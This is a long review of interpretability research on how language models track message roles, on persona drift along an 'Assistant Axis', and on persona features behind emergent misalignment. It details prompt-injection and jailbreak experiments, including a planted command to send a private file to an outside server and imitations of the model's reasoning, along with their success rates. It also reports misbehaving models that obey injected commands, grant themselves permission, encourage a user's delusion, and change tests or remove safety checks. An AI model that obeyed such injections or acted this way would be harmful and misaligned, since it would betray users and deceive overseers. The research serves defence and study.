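Ye and colleagues trained probes to measure which role a model assigns to each token. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one separately in each of the five kinds of tag, giving 1,250 sequences per model. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for instance, would appear once as a system message, once as a user message, and so on. Since the words were the same each time, the probe could learn the role only from the tag's effect on the activations.

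For a token with residual vector h, the probe gives each role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

where training sets a vector w and a number b for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability of the reasoning role is the token's "reasoning score", and the user and tool scores work the same way. Ye and colleagues left out the tag tokens themselves, so the probe had to detect how a tag changes the text that follows it. They also added filler text to keep a passage's position from revealing its role.

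Real chats would have been much worse training data because each tag tends to appear with a particular style of text. Text in user tags is often a question or instruction, while text in reasoning tags often sounds like "The user wants a short answer." A probe could classify such data almost perfectly by recognising questions. A high user score for a question on a webpage would then show only that the text was a question.

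Using the same passages for every role removes this confound from the training data, but the probe can still be sensitive to style. Few webpages read like a model's private reasoning, so if that style shifts activations in the same direction as the reasoning tag, the probe isn't trained to correct for it. A high score on untagged text therefore shows that the style and the tag have overlapping effects, but it doesn't show that the model has only one variable for both.

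### When tag and style disagree

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 percent, compared with 3 percent for the user's messages and 5 percent for the replies. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83 percent. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85 percent, and its user score was only 2 percent.

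This result comes from one conversation, in a model that suits the method unusually well. Ye and colleagues note that a linear probe can separate reasoning from other roles in fewer models than it can separate user from assistant text. Their evidence on user text is broader, covering 200 conversations and four models. They measured the user's messages first in the correct tags and then in tool tags, the mismatch that occurs in prompt injection.

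| Model | User score in user tags | Tool score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If tags determined the role, the user scores in tool tags would be close to zero. The models' own replies scored even higher for their original role, with assistant scores of 85 to 98 percent inside tool tags.

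The tags still have some effect, though percentages near 100 tend to hide it. In gpt-oss-20b, the fall from 99.7 to 87.6 percent corresponds to a change in log-odds from 5.8 to 2.0. The same shift would take a text with a less distinctive style from 88 percent to about 13 percent. In gpt-oss-120b, the log-odds fell by only about 0.3. These conversions are rough because the percentages are averages over many tokens, but they suggest that the tag affects the smaller model less than style does and has almost no effect on the larger one.

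A token's position, like its style, can outweigh a tag. Ye and colleagues found that a token's system score falls steadily as the text goes on, and that inserting system tags made no difference. This may be why models follow long system prompts less reliably.

### Role confusion and hijacked agents

Ye and colleagues tested whether misreading a role changes the model's behaviour or whether the behaviour follows the tags anyway. They simulated an agent that had to summarise a webpage containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Before the agent wrote anything, they measured the average user score of the command itself.

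They made 1,000 attempts and grouped them into bands by user score. The agent obeyed the command in 2 percent of attempts in the lowest band and 70 percent in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. The attempts reuse the same 212 variants, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,000 separate variants would. The relationship also held among only the variants that presented the command as the user's.

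They found a similar pattern with planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewording this text in a plainer style, while keeping the same argument, cut its average reasoning score from 79 to 29 percent and the attack's success rate from 61 to 10 percent. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models now mostly resist such imitations, but apparently still rely on style, detecting that the text doesn't read like their own reasoning.

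Role confusion also occurs without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known fault in Claude models, which sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real one. An agent that does this could give itself permission for something the user never approved.

Later studies partly support the link between role scores and behaviour. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probe to use the system score instead of the user score and tested it on 2,000 attacks against each of two newer models, from the Qwen and Gemma families. A random successful attack outscored a random harmless prompt 82 percent of the time in Qwen and 80 percent in Gemma. A random failed attack did so 63 and 76 percent of the time. The score therefore reflects more than the presence of suspicious text, though only slightly more in Gemma. A measure of how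 far the model's attention had moved from the user's task identified successful attacks better, at 95 and 89 percent.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found that the link between user scores and the success of planted commands depends on the model. In gpt-oss-20b, commands that succeeded had higher user scores than those that failed, at all 12 layers tested. In Qwen3-30B, the scores did not predict success. Yet Qwen3-30B is one of the models in which Ye and colleagues found that user-style text keeps a high user score inside tool tags. Apparently, a model can misread the role of a text without this determining whether it obeys the text.

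### Does changing the role variable change behaviour?

Ye and colleagues' published experiments changed the text a model read, not its activations, so the text around a command could have raised both the user score and the rate of obedience without the score affecting obedience.

Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, tried to settle this by steering. After repeating the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and getting results in the same direction, Mogford took 16 harmful requests and pushed the activations along the probe's reasoning direction without changing any text. This raised the reasoning score of reworded imitations to about 93 percent, but they still succeeded only 25 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for imitations in the original style with the same score.

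This result doesn't establish that the role score is only a by-product, because the steering method may have been too weak to change this behaviour along any direction. As a control, Mogford steered along a direction computed from the difference between successful and refused attacks. This should have changed the success rate, but it had little effect.

Mogford next copied activations at three layers from runs with the reworded text into runs with the original text. This cut the success rate from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford concluded that neither experiment could show whether the role variable causes the behaviour.

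One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's direction is indeed only a measurement of the role variable, and that their own early steering results had not been robust. The author's argument for causation instead resembles what economists call an instrumental variable. If researchers change X only by changing something else, Z, and Z can affect Y only through X, then

effect of X on Y = (change in Y) / (change in X)

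Here Z is the text around the command, X is the role the model assigns to the command, and Y is the attack's success. Suppose a new framing raises the user score by 0.4 and the success rate by 0.2. The estimated effect is then 0.2/0.4, or 0.5 per unit of user score. But if the framing also makes the command sound more urgent, and urgency accounts for half of the extra successes, the true effect is 0.25.

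The author argued that any hidden common cause would have to respond to both real tags and false claims about the source, and also influence obedience, so it would be the role variable or part of it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that a single hidden variable explains everything, but a weaker one if the framing separately affects the perceived role and how compelling the command is.

In the clearest direct test, Russinovich steered models along the direction that separates user text from tool text. This changed the success of attacks in gpt-oss-20b but had no effect in Qwen3-30B at a comparable strength. Russinovich then computed a second direction, the difference in means between cases where the model followed a planted instruction and cases where it resisted. Adding this direction raised the attack success rate by 11 to 22 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and by 14 points in Qwen3-30B,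 and subtracting it lowered the rate in both. Random directions of matched size never raised the rate.

The second direction overlaps substantially with the role direction in gpt-oss-20b. The models may differ because obedience depends on a variable meaning roughly "this is an instruction to follow", which is closely tied to the user role in one model and not in the other. As a defence, Russinovich subtracted the second direction from every token of tool output, mixing in some of the role direction for gpt-oss-20b. Attack success rates in five models fell from 21–100 percent to 0–17 percent. In most of the models, the amount subtracted was at least five times the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, so the defence pushed the models strongly away from obedience and did not test the effect of only removing the direction.

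Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied whether a model represents a command as an instruction or as data. Their prompts asked the model either to execute a request such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" or to summarise a note containing the same words. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe scored a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data 92 percent of the time. This held even when quotation marks accompanied instructions in the probe's training prompts and data in its test prompts, or the reverse.

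They then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied only the part of the activation along the role direction d from one to the other:

h′ = h + ((h_D − h) · d) d

where h_D is the activation from the other prompt. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool, although a probe could already read the role there. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98 percent of cases. Copying everything except that part changed it in only 4 to 7 percent.

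The result is weaker evidence about roles than it may seem, because both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests. They differed in which tool they called for, not in whether the text was an instruction. The direction must therefore also carry information about what the model is about to do, which is unsurprising because "execute" and "summarise" call for different actions.

A related question is which instruction a model follows when the system and the user conflict. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory instructions, such as a system message asking for JSON and a user message asking for plain text. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system in only 10 percent of conflicts. A probe on the activations just before the reply predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.80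 for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of wording.

In a test with four of the conflicts, steering with the average of the conflicts' individual probe directions raised obedience to the system from 13 to 53 percent. Steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it to only 16 percent and caused refusals and repetition. Steering also missed its target in *Who is In Charge?* (2025), where a vector meant to make a model favour the system over the user instead made it follow instructions more in general.

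All of these experiments concern how a model treats text it has read, but the role it writes in may also have a direction. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studies the bias toward behaving like an assistant in models that play the user in simulated chats. To do so, it steers these models along a direction for the user role.

### Teaching models to follow the tag

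In ordinary training chats, a message's style matches its role tag, so a model can identify roles by either one without making mistakes. Ye and colleagues had to remove the same confound from their probe's data. Edelman and colleagues divide the possible cues into content (what a message says and how it sounds) and structure (the formatting around it). Real tags are one kind of structure, but a model may also respond to ordinary text that resembles a tag.

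They tested content and structure cues separately by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when only the content was misleading, but it often failed when the structure was. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content, so structure doesn't dominate in every model. Few of the models seemed to rely on the real tags alone.

A small experiment suggests how this happens. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer network on artificial conversations in which users, tools and assistants tended to use different tokens. After training on correctly tagged conversations, the network was almost perfect on similar ones, but it attended mainly to nearby content and made errors when content was misleading. With further training on examples with misleading content, it learned to ignore the content and attend to role labels. But it didn't distinguish real tags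 from imitations, so misleading structure now caused errors.

Fine-tuning a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave a similar result. Training against misleading content worked on new examples of misleading content, but helped only slightly with a few kinds of misleading structure and not at all with imitations of Qwen's own tags. Training against misleading structure didn't help with misleading content. A model that passes tests against one kind of attack may therefore now rely on a different unreliable cue.

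Other researchers have changed the architecture so that the role no longer depends on a tag earlier in the text. One design adds a vector for the role to every token, another leaves gaps in the position numbering between messages, and a third puts each role in a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues report that these designs made models more resistant to prompt injection, but that the designers did not test them against imitation tags.

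The software that runs a model always has the true role of each message, so it can also compare that role with the one the model assigns. In Edelman and colleagues' tests, asking the model who wrote the text worked at first. Models attributed part of a tool's output to someone else exactly when a planted message had fooled them. But an attacker who knew about the question could influence the answer. Under that attack, Gemma 4 31B reported almost none of its mistakes and Qwen3.5-27B reported only a quarter.

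A role probe still detected these cases. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations made of random tokens, which have tags but no style. With false alarms on at most 1 percent of harmless texts, it detected more attacks than probes trained on realistic examples of planted messages or on single messages, as in Ye and colleagues' work. The probe can't detect attacks in which the model correctly identifies a text's role but is persuaded to obey the text anyway.

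## The Assistant character and drift away from it

A role tag marks a turn as the assistant's, but it doesn't specify what kind of speaker the assistant is. The same model can answer as a patient tutor, a pirate or a ghost. Developers train chat models to answer by default as one character, the Assistant. This character is also a mode of output, because it affects a model's tone, its descriptions of itself and whether it helps with harmful requests.

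### Many characters, one default

The variety comes from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict books, web forums and other text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Over a large body of text, it learns to produce a wide range of characters, including fictional AIs.

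Early script-style prompts showed that a model at this stage, called a base model, can already act as a rudimentary assistant. But developers want the character to be helpful and harmless without such a script, so they continue with post-training, which makes the responses they prefer more likely. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines a character that draws on others the model has already learned. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors".

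Marks and colleagues leave open how complete this account is. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) complicates it by showing that the Assistant's preference for harmless tasks also affects what the model predicts the user will say. This effect is near zero in base models, emerges in post-training and grows with model size, so post-training changes more than what the model writes as the Assistant.

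### A map of 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared it with many other characters, in five steps:

1. They used Claude to list 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and to write five system prompts for each.
2. They had each model answer 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
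3. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly (still identifying as an AI) or didn't play it. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group.
4. They averaged the residual stream at the middle layer over all the response tokens. This gave one "role vector" for full performances of a role and another for partial ones, provided there were at least ten responses of that kind.
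5. They subtracted the average of all the role vectors and applied principal component analysis, to find the directions along which the characters differ most.

They call the resulting space "persona space". It has fewer important dimensions than the number of roles would suggest.

| Model | Role vectors | Components that explain 70% of the variance | Minimum share of the leading component |
|---|---|---|---|
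| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 3.7% |

The last column follows from the one before it. The leading component is the largest, so in Gemma it must account for at least a quarter of the 70 percent, and probably more. These percentages describe differences between averaged characters. In ordinary chats, all the persona components together explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

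The leading component has bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles are ordered similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant is 3 percent of the full range away from the consultants' end. On the other nine of the top ten components, the Assistant is much closer to the middle.

A different list of characters can give a different leading component. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used social roles at five levels, from micro to macro. The leading component followed these levels and explained 53 percent of the variance in a Qwen model and 42 percent in a Llama model. The default assistant was not at an extreme but near the third level in Qwen and the fourth in Llama. Resemblance to the Assistant is therefore the main difference among the 275 roles that Lu and colleagues chose, but not necessarily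 among all the characters a model can play.

### The Assistant Axis

For their other experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced the leading component with a difference in means, which they call the Assistant Axis. They took the average activation when the model answers the questions as itself and subtracted the average role vector for responses that fully played the role. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component in all three models. They recommend the difference in means because the leading component doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model, the default Assistant was not at either end of that component.

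The test of whether the axis affects behaviour began with 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually adopt such a role but still say that they are an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When asked to be an economist, for example, the steered Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

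The second test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training, here by assigning it a character likely to comply. They produced harmful responses 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same questions without a character. Steering toward the Assistant greatly reduced harmful responses, mostly by getting the model to redirect the request to something harmless rather than refuse. Steering away from the Assistant increased them slightly.

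Lu and colleagues compared steered models with unsteered ones, not with models steered in random directions. The missing comparison matters most for the identity test, because *Neuron Persona Library* records thousands of different neurons that can make Qwen3-8B claim to be something other than an AI. The jailbreak results are better evidence that the direction itself matters, because the two pushes had opposite effects.

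### The axis before chat training

Lu and colleagues also asked whether post-training creates the axis. They repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, giving it the responses that the chat version had written. The leading components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and the vectors for each role were almost identical, with similarities above 0.99.

This shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters. But its role vectors came out nearly the same even though it was only reading text that another model had written. An average over response tokens may therefore mostly reflect what kind of character wrote the text, without showing which variable makes the model write that way.

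Steering the base models gives stronger evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant, the models described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. They also used words such as "friendly" and "kind" more often. The direction therefore affects a model's output before chat training, but at that stage it leads the model to describe helpful humans. Lu and colleagues suggest that the association with being an AI comes later. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical discussion of these results, also concludes that the axis is inherited from pre-training.

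### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is a gradual movement away from the Assistant during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy and the philosophy of AI. The chat models had no system prompt, so nothing told them to play a character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each response and projected the average onto the axis.

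The models mostly stayed in the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations, but drifted toward the role-playing end in therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever of three models played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because the user asked for a particular creative voice, and Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy.

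| Messages followed by low projections | Messages followed by high projections |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own nature | Asking for a bounded task, such as a checklist |
| Asking what an experience is like for the model | Asking a technical question |
| Asking for a specific author's voice | Asking for edits to a text |
| Disclosing emotional distress | Asking how to do something practical |

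Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next response's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change since the previous response. Much of the gradual decline may therefore come from user messages becoming more emotional or philosophical as a conversation goes on, rather than from something building up inside the model. The two are hard to separate because the user's messages also depend on what the model has already said.

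The movement is also reversible. In one conversation, the first message cast Qwen as an information broker involved in insider trading, and its projection dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations later brought the projection back into the Assistant's range. After that, Qwen refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had answered every earlier unethical question.

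### Position on the axis and harmful responses

Drift matters mainly if the other characters behave worse than the Assistant. To test whether they do, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, which gave about 1.2 million conversations. They then compared the position of the first response with how often the second response was harmful.

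Distance from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52, so a linear relation explains 15 to 27 percent of the variance in that rate. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful responses, while models far from it gave many in some roles and few in others. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful responses.

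### Activation capping

Steering toward the Assistant all the time could make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls too low. Let v be the Assistant Axis at a layer, scaled to length one, and let τ be the lowest projection allowed there. For each token, the method does the following:

1. It computes the projection h · v.
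2. If the projection is at least τ, it leaves the activation unchanged.
3. If the projection is below τ, it adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

One formula covers both cases:

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Suppose τ is 10. An activation with a projection of 12 stays the same, because min(2, 0) is 0. An activation h with a projection of 7 becomes h + 3v, which raises its projection to 10. Despite its name, the method sets only a minimum, so it doesn't limit how Assistant-like a model can be.

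To set the floor, Lu and colleagues took 912,000 responses from each model, written as the default Assistant or with various roles and traits. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections, and the 25th best balanced safety and ability. That percentile is also close to the default Assistant's average, so the method probably raises many activations in ordinary conversations, not only when the model has drifted.

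Capping had to cover several layers to be effective, and it worked best on eight layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama (56 to 71 of 80). With these settings, harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent. Anthropic's *assistant axis* page, a summary for general readers, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent. If a jailbreak set succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without capping, a 60 percent reduction would still leave it succeeding about 26 to 35 percent of the time.

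Overall scores did not fall on four tests of ability, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by trying many combinations on these same tests and jailbreaks, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was waking up, and Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When given the same user messages with capping, Qwen was more cautious and did not encourage the delusion. In other conversations, a model had encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people, and the capped version suggested contacting people instead. These replays show that capping can change individual responses, but a real user would have replied differently to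 the changed responses.

### What one axis leaves out

The evidence so far suggests that the Assistant axis works more like a dial than a switch. Projections onto it take intermediate values, conversations move along it in both directions, and stronger steering makes the model leave the Assistant character in more of its responses. Individual responses may still have thresholds, since a model usually either says it is an AI or claims to be someone else.

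Lu and colleagues also did not ablate the axis in ordinary chats, so it's unclear whether the model needs this direction to remain the Assistant. Their capping experiments show only that keeping the projection high prevents some harmful responses.

Even if adjusting a model's position along the Assistant Axis worked perfectly, it would not select a particular character. Suppose persona space had two coordinates, with the Assistant at (5, 0), an angel at (−3, 4) and a demon at (−3, −4). The angel and demon average to (−3, 0), so the axis points along the first coordinate, where both have the same value. They differ only in the second coordinate, which cancels out in the average. The actual Assistant Axis averages over hundreds of characters, so it loses many such differences.

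This may also be why steering away from the Assistant led to such different characters in the three models. Steering moves the model away from its default character, and the prompt and the model's tendencies determine which character replaces it.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line is probably too simple to represent the Assistant. *PersonaManifold* (2026) argues that personas lie on a curved surface, based on about 2,000 examples. If so, pushing a model far along a straight line could move it out of the region that contains ordinary characters, which might explain the mystical prose.

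Other directions are also tied to the model's character. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) steers with a "model persona" vector and treats it as distinct from both the Assistant Axis and the direction for refusing requests. *Many Are My Names* uses an axis of this kind only as a scale and does not treat it as the single true Assistant direction. It identifies individual sparse autoencoder features that shift a model between the Assistant and role-play. Adding a feature's direction can move the activation along the axis just because the two directions overlap, so the analysis estimates that part of the shift and subtracts it. The features still had an effect through later layers. Some of them also make the model write stories, which suggests that role-play and story-writing partly share a mechanism.

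### The axis in other languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) partially replicates this work, rebuilding the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. The English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, about the same as between two of the paper's own runs. The English result therefore doesn't depend on the full set of roles.

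They then translated the prompts and built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Random variation is unlikely to explain the Swahili result, since two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Languages with more text on the web generally had an axis closer to the English one. The same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, less strongly, in Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese was an exception in Qwen, with a cosine of only 0.621 even though there is plenty of Chinese text on the web. A language model translated the prompts, and no native speakers checked the translations.

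A floor set in English does not work for the other languages. In all 30 of them, the default Assistant's average projection onto the English axis was below the English floor, so capping would alter the model's ordinary state. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default is closer to role-play in languages with less text. Alternatively, the language itself may move activations along the English axis without changing the character.

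The English axis still worked fairly well for steering. Yoo and colleagues tested a jailbreak that assigns the model an amoral character, in nine languages other than English. A strong push toward the Assistant cut harmful assistance from 51 to 23 percent, while a push away raised it to 58 percent. Lu and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Pushing away from the Assistant along each language's own axis increased harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than pushing along the English one.

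### Does a role in the system prompt set a matching internal state?

Many applications start by giving the model an instruction such as "You are a corporate lawyer". In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested whether such an instruction produces a distinct internal state. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B six occupations, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a general professor.

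All the roles answered the same 90 questions, 15 from their own field and 75 from the fields of the others. For each question, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtracted the activation under the default prompt from the activation under the role prompt:

h̃ = h_role − h_default

This removes much of what the question contributes. They averaged the differences separately for the 15 questions and the 75, then gave the two averages equal weight so that the larger set would not dominate.

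The role vectors were stable and distinct. Across 30 repetitions for each role, every vector was closer to the average for its own role than to that of any other. Even the mergers lawyer and the law professor were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 degrees apart in Llama. A role's vectors from the two sets of questions also mostly matched, although the role often barely showed in answers about other fields. The cashier in Llama was an exception. A role prompt can therefore change a model's internal state even when its effect is hard to see in the output. But the vectors came only from answers in which a judge found at least some sign of the role, so they don't show what happens when the model ignores the prompt.

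The pushing test had mixed results. In Qwen, injecting the role vector without a role prompt raised the share of answers fully in character from 9 to 32 percent, while a random vector had no clear effect. A role prompt did about as well overall and much better in the role's own field (80 percent compared with 56). In Llama, the vector raised the share by at most 7 points, although it passed the reading test as well as it had in Qwen. A vector for French also worked in Qwen and failed in Llama, so the problem is not specific to roles. The cause may be how Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered, since other researchers have steered the same Llama model successfully.

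The six role vectors share one direction, which accounts for between 36 and 84 percent of each vector's squared length. This direction may point away from the Assistant, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues have not compared it with the Assistant Axis. In Qwen, the shared direction alone raised the proportion of in-character answers by only 4 percentage points, while the part specific to each role raised it by 17. If the shared direction is the Assistant Axis, these results would fit the example of the angel and the demon, in which a second coordinate determines the character.

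Roles set by a prompt also fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. The decline was slower in the occupational study, which scored adherence to a prompted role from 0 to 3. Between the first five and last five of 30 turns, Qwen's score fell from 2.37 to 2.19 and Llama's from 2.44 to 2.11. Using the role vector along with the prompt made the role stronger at the start in Qwen, but it then faded faster and ended at about the same level.

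## Persona features that fine-tuning turns up or down

A system prompt changes a model's character for one conversation, but fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can change it in every conversation, even on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The code alone did not cause this, because the effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

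*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found the misbehaviour in only 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to a broader set of 48. Training on other narrow faults has the same effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

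Such a broad change suggests that training moved a variable that many behaviours share. If a model's code, financial advice and political opinions depended on separate variables, there would be no reason for training on insecure code to change the other two. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that later appeared at ICLR 2026, trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Rewarding bad answers in one field again caused broad misalignment. A score carries much less information than a full example answer, so the model probably already had a representation of bad behaviour that training could strengthen. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes mentioned answering as a "bad boy persona".

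### Comparing a model before and after training

Wang and colleagues looked for this representation in GPT-4o in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model.
2. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 test questions. Eight versions had learned from bad advice and one from insecure code. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
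3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They tried 15 strengths for each of these, up to 0.75, and used the strongest one that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent.

They then focused on the ten features with the strongest effects. None of the nine features that rose more than #10 were among them, so a large rise alone is poor evidence that a feature causes misbehaviour.

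The strength in step 3 is slightly above 0.34, the relative dose at which Liu's language neuron switched Qwen to Chinese. The models and layers differ, but the comparison shows that these pushes are also strong.

### The toxic persona feature

Feature #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the people they had shot at. In chats, it activates on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation was higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless prompt 96 percent of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93 percent of the time. Because other jailbreaks also ask for harmful content, the second figure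 suggests that the feature represents a kind of character more than harm in general.

Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it a wish, for example, it asked for unlimited control over people's lives. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models made them behave better. This almost completely corrected the model trained on insecure code, but not the one trained on bad legal advice.

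Wang and colleagues also tested why training would raise the feature. They steered the original model toward #10 and measured its error in predicting the training answers. The error fell on every dataset of bad advice and rose on almost every dataset of good advice. Raising this one existing feature is therefore a quick way for training to make bad advice more likely, and it also produces the feature's other effects.

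The rise in feature #10's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the datasets of synthetic advice and code. But Wang and colleagues had used nine of those misaligned models to find the feature, so this was not an independent test. Its activation also stayed fairly low in models trained on human-written answers, even though some of these models gave misaligned and often incoherent replies. Wang and colleagues think this misalignment is a different effect. If so, #10 tracks one way that models become misaligned and can miss others.

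### Did it move before the misbehaviour?

To find out how much bad data causes emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. On the 44 test questions, misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. Feature #10 was already substantially more active at 5 percent bad data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

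This shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not that the feature gives advance warning within a training run, because each mixture produced a different model. A longer or harder test might also have found misbehaviour at 5 percent.

A second result supports this possibility. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tasks, such as changing the tests that the code had to pass. The model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, yet feature #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks. The feature's higher activity therefore reflected a change that the main test missed.

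Wang and colleagues also asked whether they could have found feature #10 without knowing what misbehaviour to look for. When they repeated the ranking on the training examples instead of the test questions, #10 came 58th. A researcher who read descriptions of the top 100 features would have found it and the three main sarcasm features, but would still have needed to test the model's behaviour to show what these features do.

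The change was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of good health advice cut it to 0.5 percent. But after the health advice, #10 remained above its original level, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A model can therefore score well on general questions while keeping part of the original change.

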